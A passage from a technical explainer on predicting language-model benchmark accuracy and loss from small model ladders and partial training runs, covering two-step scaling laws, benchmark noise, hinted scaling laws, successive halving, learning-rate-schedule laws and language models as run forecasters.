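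The task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes and measured in bits. The second step turns it into accuracy with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

Here a is negative, so accuracy rises as the loss falls. The constant b is the accuracy at very low loss, a + b is the accuracy at very high loss, L₀ is the midpoint of the curve and k sets its steepness. For MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, the fitted values were a = −0.74, b = 1.00, k = 4.83 and L₀ = 0.62. At high loss the curve therefore levels off at 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The curve gives an accuracy of 36% at a task loss of 1.0 bits per byte, and 41%, 48% and 56% at losses of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The same drop in loss raises accuracy more in the middle of the curve than near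 the guessing level.

The team trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using the same data and architecture as the two OLMo 2 models it wanted to forecast. The first step used the average loss over each small model's last five checkpoints. The second step used about 1,400 checkpoints from throughout the runs, because models of different sizes fell on the same curve. The team dropped the first 10% of each run, smoothed the rest, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the fit stable.

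One target had 7 billion parameters and trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion and trained on 5 trillion. The ladder used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. The forecasts extrapolated by factors of about 80 and 200. The table gives the forecast errors in percentage points of accuracy. The last two columns give the errors when the ordinary loss on C4 is used instead of the task loss.

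| Benchmark | Questions | 7B, task loss | 13B, task loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
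| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The forecasts were good for four benchmarks and poor for the two ARC sets of school science questions. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ARC-Challenge, the first step overestimated the task loss by 7.0%, and the second step would have been off by 7.6% even with the true task loss. The combined error was 16.9% of the actual accuracy. On Social IQa, which asks about everyday social situations, the two steps' errors of 4.3% and 4.7% partly canceled, leaving a combined error of 2.0%.

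The C4 loss gave smaller errors than the task loss on average across the eight benchmarks, mostly because of ARC. Bhagia and colleagues still recommend the task loss, which did better on the two largest benchmarks and should suit a wider range of tasks. The task loss is also safer for choosing between datasets, because the C4 loss would favor a dataset that resembles C4.

The team later applied the same ladder to a model with 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion training tokens, which took nearly 600 times the compute of the largest ladder run. Prediction errors were larger overall but stayed within 3 points for HellaSwag, Social IQa and PIQA (a test of physical common sense). Shrinking the ladder hurt the predictions more. Cutting its compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the 7-billion-parameter target's compute raised the relative error on MMLU from 1.3% to about 12%. Adding larger models to the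 ladder helped more than training the small ones for longer.

Question format also matters. In these forecasts, the option with the lowest loss counts as the model's answer. In the more familiar exam format, the prompt lists the options and the model replies with a letter. Small models score no better than chance in this format. Forecasting MMLU accuracy in it required checkpoints from the first quarter to half of the target run, so such a forecast would be little use for choosing a recipe before training.

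All of these models used the same recipe, so the average error of 4 points does not show whether the method would pick the right candidate. DataDecide found that scaling laws using these two steps were no better for choosing among candidates than ranking the candidates at one small model size.

### How many benchmarks scale predictably

Lourie and colleagues checked all 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had tested its models. They counted a task as predictable if accuracy followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this criterion. On each of the others, accuracy either fell as the loss improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to classify.

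Accuracy on a benchmark can be predictable in one study but not in another, so a developer can't rely on someone else's smooth plot. CommonsenseQA accuracy rose and fell in Gadre's results but followed a smooth curve in DataDecide's, partly because the two teams used different numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in DataDecide because the models' losses covered too narrow a range.

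The 39% applies to one collection of tasks and one family of curves, and some of the other tasks might fit another formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss and predict accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale it so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

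Q = (accuracy − guessing accuracy)/(1 − guessing accuracy)

Suppose a recipe's rescaled accuracy Q is 20% at 10^20 FLOPs and 35% at 10^21. Then −log Q falls from 1.609 to 1.050, which is multiplication by 0.652. Multiplying by the same factor twice more gives forecasts of 50% at 10^22 and 64% at 10^23. If noise had raised the second measurement by 2 points, to 37%, the forecast at 10^23 would be 68%. The formula has only two constants, which limits how much noise can change the forecast, but the 2-point error more than doubles over two tenfold increases in compute.

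The team fitted this law to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, all with 20 tokens per parameter, and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two-step methods had average errors of more than 4. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the difference to errors building up from one step to the next. A version of the law with separate terms for parameters and tokens had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, some of which had more tokens per parameter than any run used in the fit.

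These are good results, but they only partly answer Lourie's objection. The team tested popular benchmarks and left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing. Fitting the law requires several small models that can already do the task. The team also extrapolated much less far than the OLMo ladder did. Skipping the loss does not help by itself. Bhagia and colleagues had tried a one-step formula with seven constants, and its average error was over 30 points.

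Another approach is to replace the formula with a neural network, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* does with NeuNeu, which was trained on 144 of DataDecide's runs. NeuNeu predicts a run's later benchmark scores from its scores so far and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 individual tokens. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for sigmoid curves, even though the sigmoids were given the true future loss. NeuNeu also gives a range with each forecast, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

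About 90% of the improvement remained when the network was given only the earlier benchmark scores, without token probabilities. Much of NeuNeu's advantage therefore comes from the run's own earlier scores, which the sigmoids did not use. NeuNeu needs the first 20% of a run, so it is useful for runs already under way, but it has not been shown to forecast a large model's accuracy from small models.

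### How noisy benchmark scores are

Changing the random seed can change a benchmark score by more than many real improvements do. Allen-Zhu trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic comparisons of architectures. Between seeds, scores varied by up to 4 points on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, by 3 points on BoolQ, and by up to 9 points on a task that involves extracting facts from documents. Fixing the data order and changing only the initialization gave similar variation. Published gains at this scale are often about 2 points.

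Some differences between architectures don't appear at this scale even without noise. When a question required combining two stated facts, every architecture scored 30% to 36%, close to what guessing would score. Allen-Zhu instead trains small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links. Several of the resulting rankings also appeared in preliminary runs of models with up to 8 billion parameters. These tasks can show that an architecture lacks a particular skill, but not how well it will score on a given benchmark.

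The number of questions in a benchmark also limits how precisely it can measure accuracy. At 50% accuracy, the standard error from sampling the questions is 2.2 percentage points on OpenBookQA, which has 500 questions, and 0.4 on MMLU, which has 14,042. Some of this error cancels when comparing candidates on the same questions.

To judge whether a benchmark can separate candidates, *Signal and Noise* divides the spread between models by the variation within a run:

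signal = (highest score − lowest score)/average score

noise = standard deviation over the final checkpoints/average score

If 25 candidates score between 40% and 46%, and the scores of a typical run's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the signal-to-noise ratio is the 6-point range divided by 0.5, or about 12. If the candidates were evenly spaced, neighbors would still be only half a standard deviation apart. A ratio below about 4 is no evidence of a real difference, because the best and worst of 25 identical models would differ by about 4 standard deviations on average by chance.

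Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy when small DataDecide models predicted the ranking at 1 billion parameters. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted decision accuracy well. The ratio is useful to developers because it requires only the small runs, whereas measuring decision accuracy also requires the large ones.

Noise also seems to make accuracy forecasts worse, but the evidence depends heavily on one benchmark. Across ten benchmarks, Bhagia and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the variation in task loss over the last checkpoints and the error of the second step for the 7-billion-parameter model. WinoGrande, a pronoun test, has both the highest noise and by far the largest error, and without it the correlation in their published figures falls to about 0.33.

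Averaging each model's score over its last few checkpoints takes no extra training. In *Signal and Noise*, doing this for both the small and large models raised decision accuracy on a 30-task average from 68.9% to 71.3%, though the gain on individual tasks was usually below 1 point. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. The paper suggests that a low ratio may also help identify subjects with many wrong answer keys, since 10 of the 20 worst-labeled subjects were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subjects, so an overlap of about seven would be expected by chance.

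### Metrics that work better at small scale

Accuracy discards a lot of information. A model that raises the probability of the correct option from 5% to 20% has improved substantially, but its accuracy stays the same if it still gives a wrong option a higher probability. The effect is stronger when a model has to produce a whole answer exactly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. It produces the full answer with probability p^10, which is 0.1% for p = 0.5, 11% for p = 0.8 and 60% for p = 0.95. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric produces many sudden jumps in ability in this way.

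A developer can avoid much of this problem by measuring the likelihood a model assigns to the correct answer. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues used likelihoods from small models to predict which dataset would give the higher accuracy at 1 billion parameters. At most small scales, these likelihoods predicted the better dataset at least as well as the small models' accuracy did. Predictions from likelihood metrics were correct more than 80% of the time on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks, with 0.01% of the target model's compute.

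*Signal and Noise* tested a similar metric, the bits per byte that Bhagia and colleagues used as their task loss. The next table compares it with each benchmark's usual score. The signal-to-noise ratios are for models with 1 billion parameters, and the decision accuracies show how well models with 150 million parameters predict the larger models' ranking.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
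|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 11.8 | 14.9 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| PIQA | 4.2 | 8.8 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| HumanEval (code) | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K (math) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |

The gains are largest for math, where small models solve so few problems that ranking them by score is no better than chance. However, *Signal and Noise* defines decision accuracy with the same metric at both scales, so the last column shows how well bits per byte in small models predicts the ranking of large models by bits per byte, not by problems solved. The DataDecide result is more relevant to a developer who cares about accuracy.

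The likelihood of the correct answer also leaves out the wrong options, even though accuracy depends on them. Bhagia and colleagues tried a loss that includes them. When they used its actual value, it predicted accuracy slightly better than the ordinary task loss, with an average error of 2.75% instead of 3.6%. But its values lay in such a narrow range that small errors in forecasting the loss led to large errors in predicted accuracy. On PIQA, a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 nats corresponded to a rise from chance to 83% accuracy. When the team forecast this loss as well, the errors on MMLU were 9 and 10 points.

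Bits per byte on the correct answers is a good default metric for choosing a recipe at small scale. Once the small models score clearly above guessing, the developer should also measure ordinary accuracy and check that both metrics rank the recipes the same way.

### When some seeds learn a skill and others do not

Some jumps in benchmark performance remain even with better metrics. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found tasks on which runs of the same recipe split into two distinct groups, those that learned the skill and those that did not. The share of successful runs rises gradually with model size. But someone who trains only one model at each size may see a sudden jump, because one run fails to learn the skill and the next one learns it.

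Researchers trained hundreds of tiny models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the distribution of scores across runs had two peaks. None of the one-layer models could add the longer numbers. At three layers, some runs suddenly succeeded, well below the size at which most runs did.

Repeating full language-model training hundreds of times would take too much compute, so the team approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training on news text mixed with different proportions of MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, its runs split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or higher. Above 20%,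 all of them scored around the guessing level or better. The larger model consistently reached that level with only 10%.

The two groups also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, so the choice of accuracy as the metric did not create them. The distribution of overall training loss across runs had a single peak, so a developer watching only that loss would have no sign that some runs had failed to learn the skill.

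This experiment is weaker evidence about full pretraining. The models that scored near zero had started from a trained model with damaged layers, and they had failed to produce an answer in the required format, which is a simpler skill than the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. Variation between seeds could still mislead a developer comparing recipes. If 30% of a recipe's small runs learn a skill, three runs with different seeds will all fail to learn it 34% of the time. If the developer trains one run of each of two equally good candidates with this success rate, one will succeed and the other fail 42% of the time.

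Averaging such scores is also misleading, because an average of 20% may not match the score of any actual run. Zhao and colleagues recommend forecasting the probability of success and the score of successful runs separately. Estimating the probability takes many seeds. If three of ten seeds succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Running enough seeds is practical only for very small models, so a developer who sees scores fall into two groups in a ladder should usually use another benchmark to choose between recipes.

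### Giving small models hints

On hard benchmarks, all the small models may score near zero, which leaves no trend in accuracy to extrapolate. On GSM8K, for example, the Delphi ladder's models trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs solve only 0.5% to 2% of the problems, while the model trained with 10^23 FLOPs solves 25.9%. Held, who introduced Delphi, instead used outside models to learn how loss relates to accuracy. This works only if those models follow the same relationship as the ladder, which is doubtful when their training data differ.

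van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the benchmark easier instead. They give each model part of a worked solution and measure how accuracy changes with the amount of help, H. At H = 0 the model gets the original problem. They tested three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of the solution in the prompt. At H = 0.5, the model sees the first half, reworded if necessary so that it does not reveal the final answer.
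- Masking shows the whole solution with some words hidden. At H = 0.5, half of the words are visible.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. A logit is the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting scores into probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model being tested.

The team then fits one formula to all the models and hint levels:

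accuracy = max(F, l + (u − l)·σ(β₁c + β₂H + β₃))

Here c is the base-10 logarithm of compute, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid. F is the accuracy of models too weak to do the task, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. Because c and H are added inside the sigmoid, a hint has the same effect as a certain amount of extra compute. Setting H to 0 and c to the target's value gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

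In an invented example, F = 0, l = 0, u = 1, β₁ = 1.5, β₂ = 6 and β₃ = −35. A model trained with 10^20 FLOPs scores σ(−5), or 0.7%, without hints. At H = 0.5 its accuracy rises to σ(−2), or 12%, which a model with 100 times the compute would reach without hints. At H = 1 it is 73%. The small model's hinted scores therefore show the shape of the curve, and the law forecasts 38% for an unhinted model at 10^23 FLOPs.

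Logit mixing forecast the 10^23-FLOP model's GSM8K score to within 3 points, using a fit to Delphi models of up to 10^20 FLOPs. A sigmoid fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast that was 13 points too low, and including models of up to 10^22 FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points. Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

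Partial solutions in the prompt were not enough for the Delphi result, because the small models could barely use them. With truncation, models below 10^22 FLOPs solved at most 12% of the problems even when they saw the entire solution. Forecasts from masking alone or truncation alone were well off when extrapolating by more than a factor of ten, though the average of the two did better. The teacher that worked was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the full solution in its prompt.

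An accurate forecast also required several seeds. After the team added runs to the ladder so that most compute budgets had three seeds, the average error over nine choices of fitting data was 3.3 points, and the worst was 6.6. With only the original seeds, the average error was 10.2 points. The large model's score was already available, so the forecast is weaker evidence than Marin's preregistered forecasts of loss. The ordinary sigmoid was also easy to beat because almost all the scores it was fitted to were near zero.

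Hinted laws are promising but untested for choosing between recipes. Logit mixing works best when the teacher and the candidates share a tokenizer, so it can't easily be used to compare tokenizers. At high hint levels, a very weak model can score better than a stronger one because it interferes less with the teacher. When the hints are in the prompt, training on a dataset full of worked solutions might improve a model's ability to follow hints more than its ability to solve problems alone. The developer should at least check that the ranking stays the same over a range of hint levels.

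The closest test so far used existing models with nearly equal scores. van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that solved between 0.06% and 0.81% of problems from AIME, a math competition, and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. They then tried to recover that order from one attempt per problem. Giving the models truncated solutions as hints raised the share of model pairs ordered correctly by about 16 percentage points. Matching this without hints took about five attempts per problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the gain was about 13 points. But on that benchmark, ranking the models by the share of problems they solved at least once in 50 attempts gave an order almost unrelated to their ranking by average score, so a developer has to decide which measure matters before choosing a model.

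## Deciding early which runs to continue

Sometimes a developer starts several candidates at large scale with only enough compute to finish one or two. Each run's loss curve is more direct evidence about that candidate than a smaller model can give. But gathering this evidence takes a lot of compute, because each step of a dropped run uses as much as a step of one the developer finishes.

Choshen and colleagues found that reliably forecasting a model's final loss from its own checkpoints took up to 30% of the full training run. When model size is fixed, the parameter term of the Chinchilla law is constant, so the forecast only has to extend the effect of more tokens. A developer who trains five candidates for 30% of their length and then finishes the best one uses the compute of 2.2 full runs instead of 5. The ladders in the earlier worked budget compared five candidates using 6% to 11% of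 the compute of one full run. Forecasting from partial runs therefore makes most sense for the few candidates that a ladder can't separate, or for tuning settings at a moderate scale.

### Keeping the current leaders

The simplest approach, successive halving, makes no forecast. It trains many candidates briefly, drops those with the worst results, and trains the survivors for longer. *Scaling Laws for Hyperparameter Optimization* (Kadra, Wistuba and colleagues, 2023) describes it as widely used. For example, a developer with 27 candidates, each needing 27 units of compute to finish, could keep the best third after 1, 3 and 9 units per candidate, leaving one to train in full.

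| Runs in training | Trained up to length | Cost if runs resume from checkpoints | Cost if runs restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| 9 | 3 | 18 | 27 |
| 3 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| 1 | 27 | 18 | 27 |
| Total | | 81 | 108 |

Finishing all 27 runs would cost 729 units, so the developer saves 89% of the compute by resuming runs, or 85% by restarting them.

The method works if the runs' loss curves mostly don't cross. For example, suppose run A's loss follows 2.0 + 1.0t^(−0.2) and run B's follows 2.0 + 1.2t^(−0.3), where t is how long the run has trained. Run A has the lower loss until t ≈ 6.2, and run B has the lower loss after that, so choosing between them before the curves cross would drop the run that does better with longer training.

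| Length | Loss of A | Loss of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.200 |
| 3 | 2.803 | 2.863 |
| 9 | 2.644 | 2.621 |
| 27 | 2.517 | 2.446 |

B would finish 0.07 nats ahead of A, but it starts 0.2 behind. If nine other runs have a loss below 3.2 at length 1, the developer drops B after less than 4% of its training. Skipping this cut would help, because B is only 0.06 behind A at length 3. Training all 27 runs to length 3, nine of them to length 9 and three to the end takes 189 units, still only 26% of what it would take to train all 27 to the end.

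A common variant, Hyperband, runs successive halving several times, with different trade-offs between the number of runs and the length of the first stage. Kadra and colleagues instead pause runs without dropping them, so a run that starts slowly can resume later. They train a neural network to predict the three constants of a power law for a run's curve from the run's settings, so the forecast for a run with few measurements also draws on data from the other runs. They use five copies of the network to get a range of forecasts. The method trains the most promising run a little further, such as for one pass over the data, and then updates the forecasts. It gave the best results among eight methods on benchmarks covering 59 datasets of tables, images and text.

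Successive halving also fails when the candidates' learning-rate schedules differ, because a run's loss understates its progress until its learning rate has decayed. In that case, restarting can be worth the extra 27 units, because the developer can give each run a schedule that ends at the next cut and compare only finished runs.

### Extrapolating a run's own curve

To catch a slow starter, the developer has to forecast where its curve is heading. In 2015, Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter modeled a run's curve as a weighted sum of 11 standard growth curves plus random noise. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, use a version with three: a power law, a slower logarithmic curve and a more flexible exponential one. Written for a score that rises during training, such as accuracy, the first two are

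c − a·t^(−α)

c − a/log(t + 1)

Many combinations of weights and constants fit the start of a curve about equally well. Domhan and colleagues therefore used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random search that visits combinations more often the better they explain the data. Each visited combination gives one forecast. The developer estimates the run's chance of beating the best model so far as the share of forecasts in which it does, and stops the run if that chance falls below 5%.

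Whether to continue a run depends on both its forecast final loss and the uncertainty of that forecast. Suppose the best finished run has a loss of 2.28 and a new run's forecast is 2.33. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.04, the new run has an 11% chance of finishing with a lower loss than the best run and should continue. If the standard deviation is 0.02, the chance is 0.6% and the developer should stop the run.

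At its most accurate setting, the random search took over 100 seconds per curve. Adriaensen and colleagues replaced it with LC-PFN, a neural network they trained on 10 million simulated curves from the three-curve model. The network learned to predict the rest of each curve from its start. Given the start of a real run, it produces a probability distribution for every later point in less than a tenth of a second, and its accuracy is similar to or better than the random search's.

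They tested LC-PFN with the 5% rule on 53 tasks, with enough compute for 20 full runs on each. The candidates came one at a time in random order, and a stopped run could not resume. On 45 tasks, stopping runs by this rule produced equally good models two to six times faster than finishing every run. The rule failed on all three tasks from the image benchmark NAS-Bench-201, where the curves bend in a way that none of the simulated ones did. Most of the tasks involved small networks trained with many passes over their data, so the speedup may not be the same for language-model pretraining.

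### Laws that include the learning-rate schedule

LC-PFN receives only the curve, so it has no way to anticipate a drop in loss from a learning-rate decay that has not started. Tissue, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing*, add the schedule to the formula. At step s, the loss is

L(s) = L₀ + A·S₁^(−α) − C·S₂

S₁ is the sum of the learning rates at all steps so far, a rough measure of how far the parameters have moved. S₂ measures how much the rate has fallen, with a delay:

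m(i) = λ·m(i−1) + η(i−1) − η(i)

S₂ = m(1) + m(2) + … + m(s)

Here η(i) is the learning rate at step i and λ is 0.999. The law includes a delay because the loss keeps falling for a while after the learning rate stops falling. Tissue and colleagues fitted the law to two 20,000-step runs of a model with 594 million parameters, one with a constant learning rate and one with a cosine schedule. The fitted law then predicted the full loss curves of 60,000-step runs under schedules not used in the fit, with an average error of about 0.2%.

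Their fitted constants show how easily a current leader can mislead. The law was

L = 2.628 + 0.429·S₁^(−0.550) − 0.411·S₂

For example, two 60,000-step runs, with warmup ignored, might differ only in how they lower the learning rate from a peak of 0.0002. One lowers it linearly from the first step to the last. The other holds it constant for the first 80% of the steps, then lowers it to zero over the last 20%.

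| Step | Loss with steady decay | Loss with late decay |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 2.894 | 2.893 |
| 30,000 | 2.776 | 2.788 |
| 48,000 | 2.727 | 2.752 |
| 60,000 | 2.707 | 2.669 |

With 80% of training done, the run with steady decay leads by 0.024 nats, but it finishes 0.039 nats behind. The size of this reversal is only illustrative because it depends on constants from a single model at a single peak learning rate.

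The law is harder to use for choosing between runs whose learning rate hasn't started to fall, because S₂ is still zero and the curves contain no information about C. The developer has to estimate C from smaller runs of each candidate, or copy a checkpoint and decay its learning rate in a short branch. Using one value for all candidates would assume that decay helps them equally, which may be false. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (2026) uses the same S₂ term for models that handle images and text. In that study, decay recovered a substantial part of the extra text loss in training mixes with little text. Decay also narrowed the gap between two ways of combining images and text, but didn't change which was better.

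Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, replace the last term of the law with a sum over every drop in the learning rate:

B·Σ (η(k−1) − η(k))·G(η(k)^(−γ)·S(k))

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^(−β)

S(k) is the sum of the learning rates since step k. In both laws, the effect of each drop in the learning rate builds up and then levels off. In Tissue's law, this takes a few thousand steps at any learning rate. In Luo's law, it depends on the sum of the learning rates since the drop, so a drop just before the end of training has little time to take effect. Luo's law has seven constants, which Luo and colleagues fit to the full loss curves of at most three runs. The law was accurate enough for them to design a new schedule that beat the usual cosine schedule on a 400-million-parameter model.

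### Language models as forecasters

An experienced researcher watching a run knows its settings and code as well as its curve. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can use this information too. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, contains 682 real training runs. For each run, the language model gets the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description and parts of the training code, and predicts the curve at eight later points.

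Because the runs measure different things, the team compared each forecast's error with the error from simply repeating the last observed value. The skill score is

S = 1 − R

where R is the geometric mean of these error ratios. Repeating the last value scores 0, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The team tested 11 language models and a range of other forecasters.

| Type of run | Runs | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
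|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 150 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning (loss) | 150 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 150 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared by the public (mixed) | 232 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

When the team pooled the pretraining and fine-tuning runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 and LC-PFN, the best curve fitter, scored 0.62. So on smooth loss curves, a small network given no details of the experiment does nearly as well as a large language model. The language models' advantage was much larger on rewards, which are noisy. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the best model on rewards, about a third of its lead over the curve fitters came from the description and code. The public runs were harder for every method, mainly because their logs had few measurements.

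The language models also made better forecasts from short curves. On a smaller set of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.51 to 0.54 after seeing 10% of the run, while LC-PFN scored 0.18. When the team gave GPT-5.6 Sol the complete curves of three similar past runs, its typical error fell by 39%, but the error more than doubled on 11% to 16% of its forecasts. Developers who keep detailed logs of old runs can use them this way.

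None of the methods reliably flagged runs that would later fail. The team mixed 100 runs that failed with 200 similar healthy ones. With 2% of the training budget left before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). With 10% left, this fell to between 61% and 67%. When the team allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general monitor caught 41% of the failures. The only monitor that did better was a threshold on the quantity the team had used to label 38 of the failures.

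#### From forecasts to choices

The team then replayed past pretraining sweeps, in which developers had trained several versions of a model with different settings. Each method saw 20% of every run and chose which ones to finish. Finishing m out of n runs takes a share of the full compute equal to

0.2 + 0.8·m/n

The team looked for the fewest runs each method could finish while keeping its average gap from the best final loss within 1% of the sweep's range.

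| Sweeps | Compute when keeping the current leaders | Compute when following GPT-5.6 Sol | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin (6 sweeps, 63 runs) | 44.1% (a quarter of the runs) | 29.3% (one run) | 33.5% |
| DCLM (4 sweeps, 22 runs) | 63.1% (half of the runs) | 36.2% (one run) | 42.6% |

These savings come from only ten sweeps. The Marin saving is fragile because GPT-5.6 Sol's average shortfall there only just met the target, at 1.0% of the range, with an interval from 0% to 2.3%. The team also let each method finish a quarter of the runs in a wider set of 33 sweeps. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than keeping the current leaders in one sweep, tied in 30 and did worse in two. No forecaster was significantly better than keeping the leaders on any group of sweeps, and the forecasts did not help on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

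A high skill score doesn't guarantee a good choice, for the same reason that a small forecast error doesn't. On the Marin sweeps, Claude Opus 5 had a higher skill score than GPT-5.6 Sol (0.80 against 0.75), but when Opus 5 could finish only one run per sweep, it missed the best final loss by 19% of the range.

In the same replay, successive halving kept the best half of the runs at 20% of training, a quarter of the original runs at 35% and one at 50%, ranking them only by their latest values. Its regret was at most 0.0068 nats on pretraining and fine-tuning, less than the seed noise that Kim and colleagues measured. For a sweep of 16 runs, it takes 34% of the compute needed to train every run to the end.

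Language models seem most useful when the developer knows about a change that does not yet show in the curve. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models, some of which stopped updating their embeddings after the first 20% of the run. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the better run in all 36 pairs that differed in it, while picking the run currently ahead would have been right in only 46%. Assuming that every described change did harm would also have scored 100%, so the team ran another experiment in which half of the changes helped. The models were right on 36 and 35 of the 36 pairs. They were less reliable on learning-rate schedules. For pairs that differed only in the length of the final decay, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 45%.

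### When loss curves share one shape

The start of a run is easier to interpret if the developer knows what the rest of a healthy run should look like. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, found that well-scaled models of different sizes follow the same curve after a simple rescaling. If x is the fraction of training completed, the rescaled loss is

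ℓ(x) = (loss at x − E)/(final loss − E)

where E is the irreducible loss. The curves are then said to collapse onto one another.

The Chinchilla law explains why. For a compute-optimal run, αA/N^α equals βB/D^β, so the data term at the end of training is r = α/β times the parameter term. With a constant learning rate, the data term at fraction x is x^(−β) times its final value. Dividing by the final reducible loss gives

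ℓ(x) = (1 + r·x^(−β))/(1 + r)

The formula no longer includes model size, so with the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, every compute-optimal run has a reducible loss 32% above its final value a quarter of the way through training. A decaying learning rate changes the loss curve in nearly the same way for every model size.

With decay, the curves differed less between models than between seeds of a single model, in some cases over the last half of training. Qiu and colleagues explain that dividing by a run's own final loss cancels much of its random variation. The match broke down when they scaled the learning rate or the amount of data badly, even when the final losses hardly changed. Their transformers had only 10 million to 80 million parameters and learned to predict image data and chess moves.

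Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same pattern in language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They simply divide each loss by the final loss, without subtracting a floor. The curves match if the models have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of tokens per parameter and the same value of

τ = batch size/(learning rate × weight decay × training tokens)

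τ is roughly the share of training over which AdamW, a common optimizer, averages its updates. If a developer trains on ten times as many tokens and changes nothing else, τ falls to a tenth and the curve changes shape. Meta's Llama 2 models varied in both τ and tokens per parameter, and their curves do not match.

#### Choosing settings from partial runs

Knowing the shape of a loss curve also makes it possible to forecast a run's final loss. Suppose small runs show that one setting's loss at 30% of training is 1.12 times its final loss, while another setting's is 1.15 times. If the large runs have losses of 2.80 and 2.84 at that point, their forecast final losses are 2.80/1.12 = 2.50 and 2.84/1.15 = 2.47, so the second run should finish with the lower loss even though it is currently behind.

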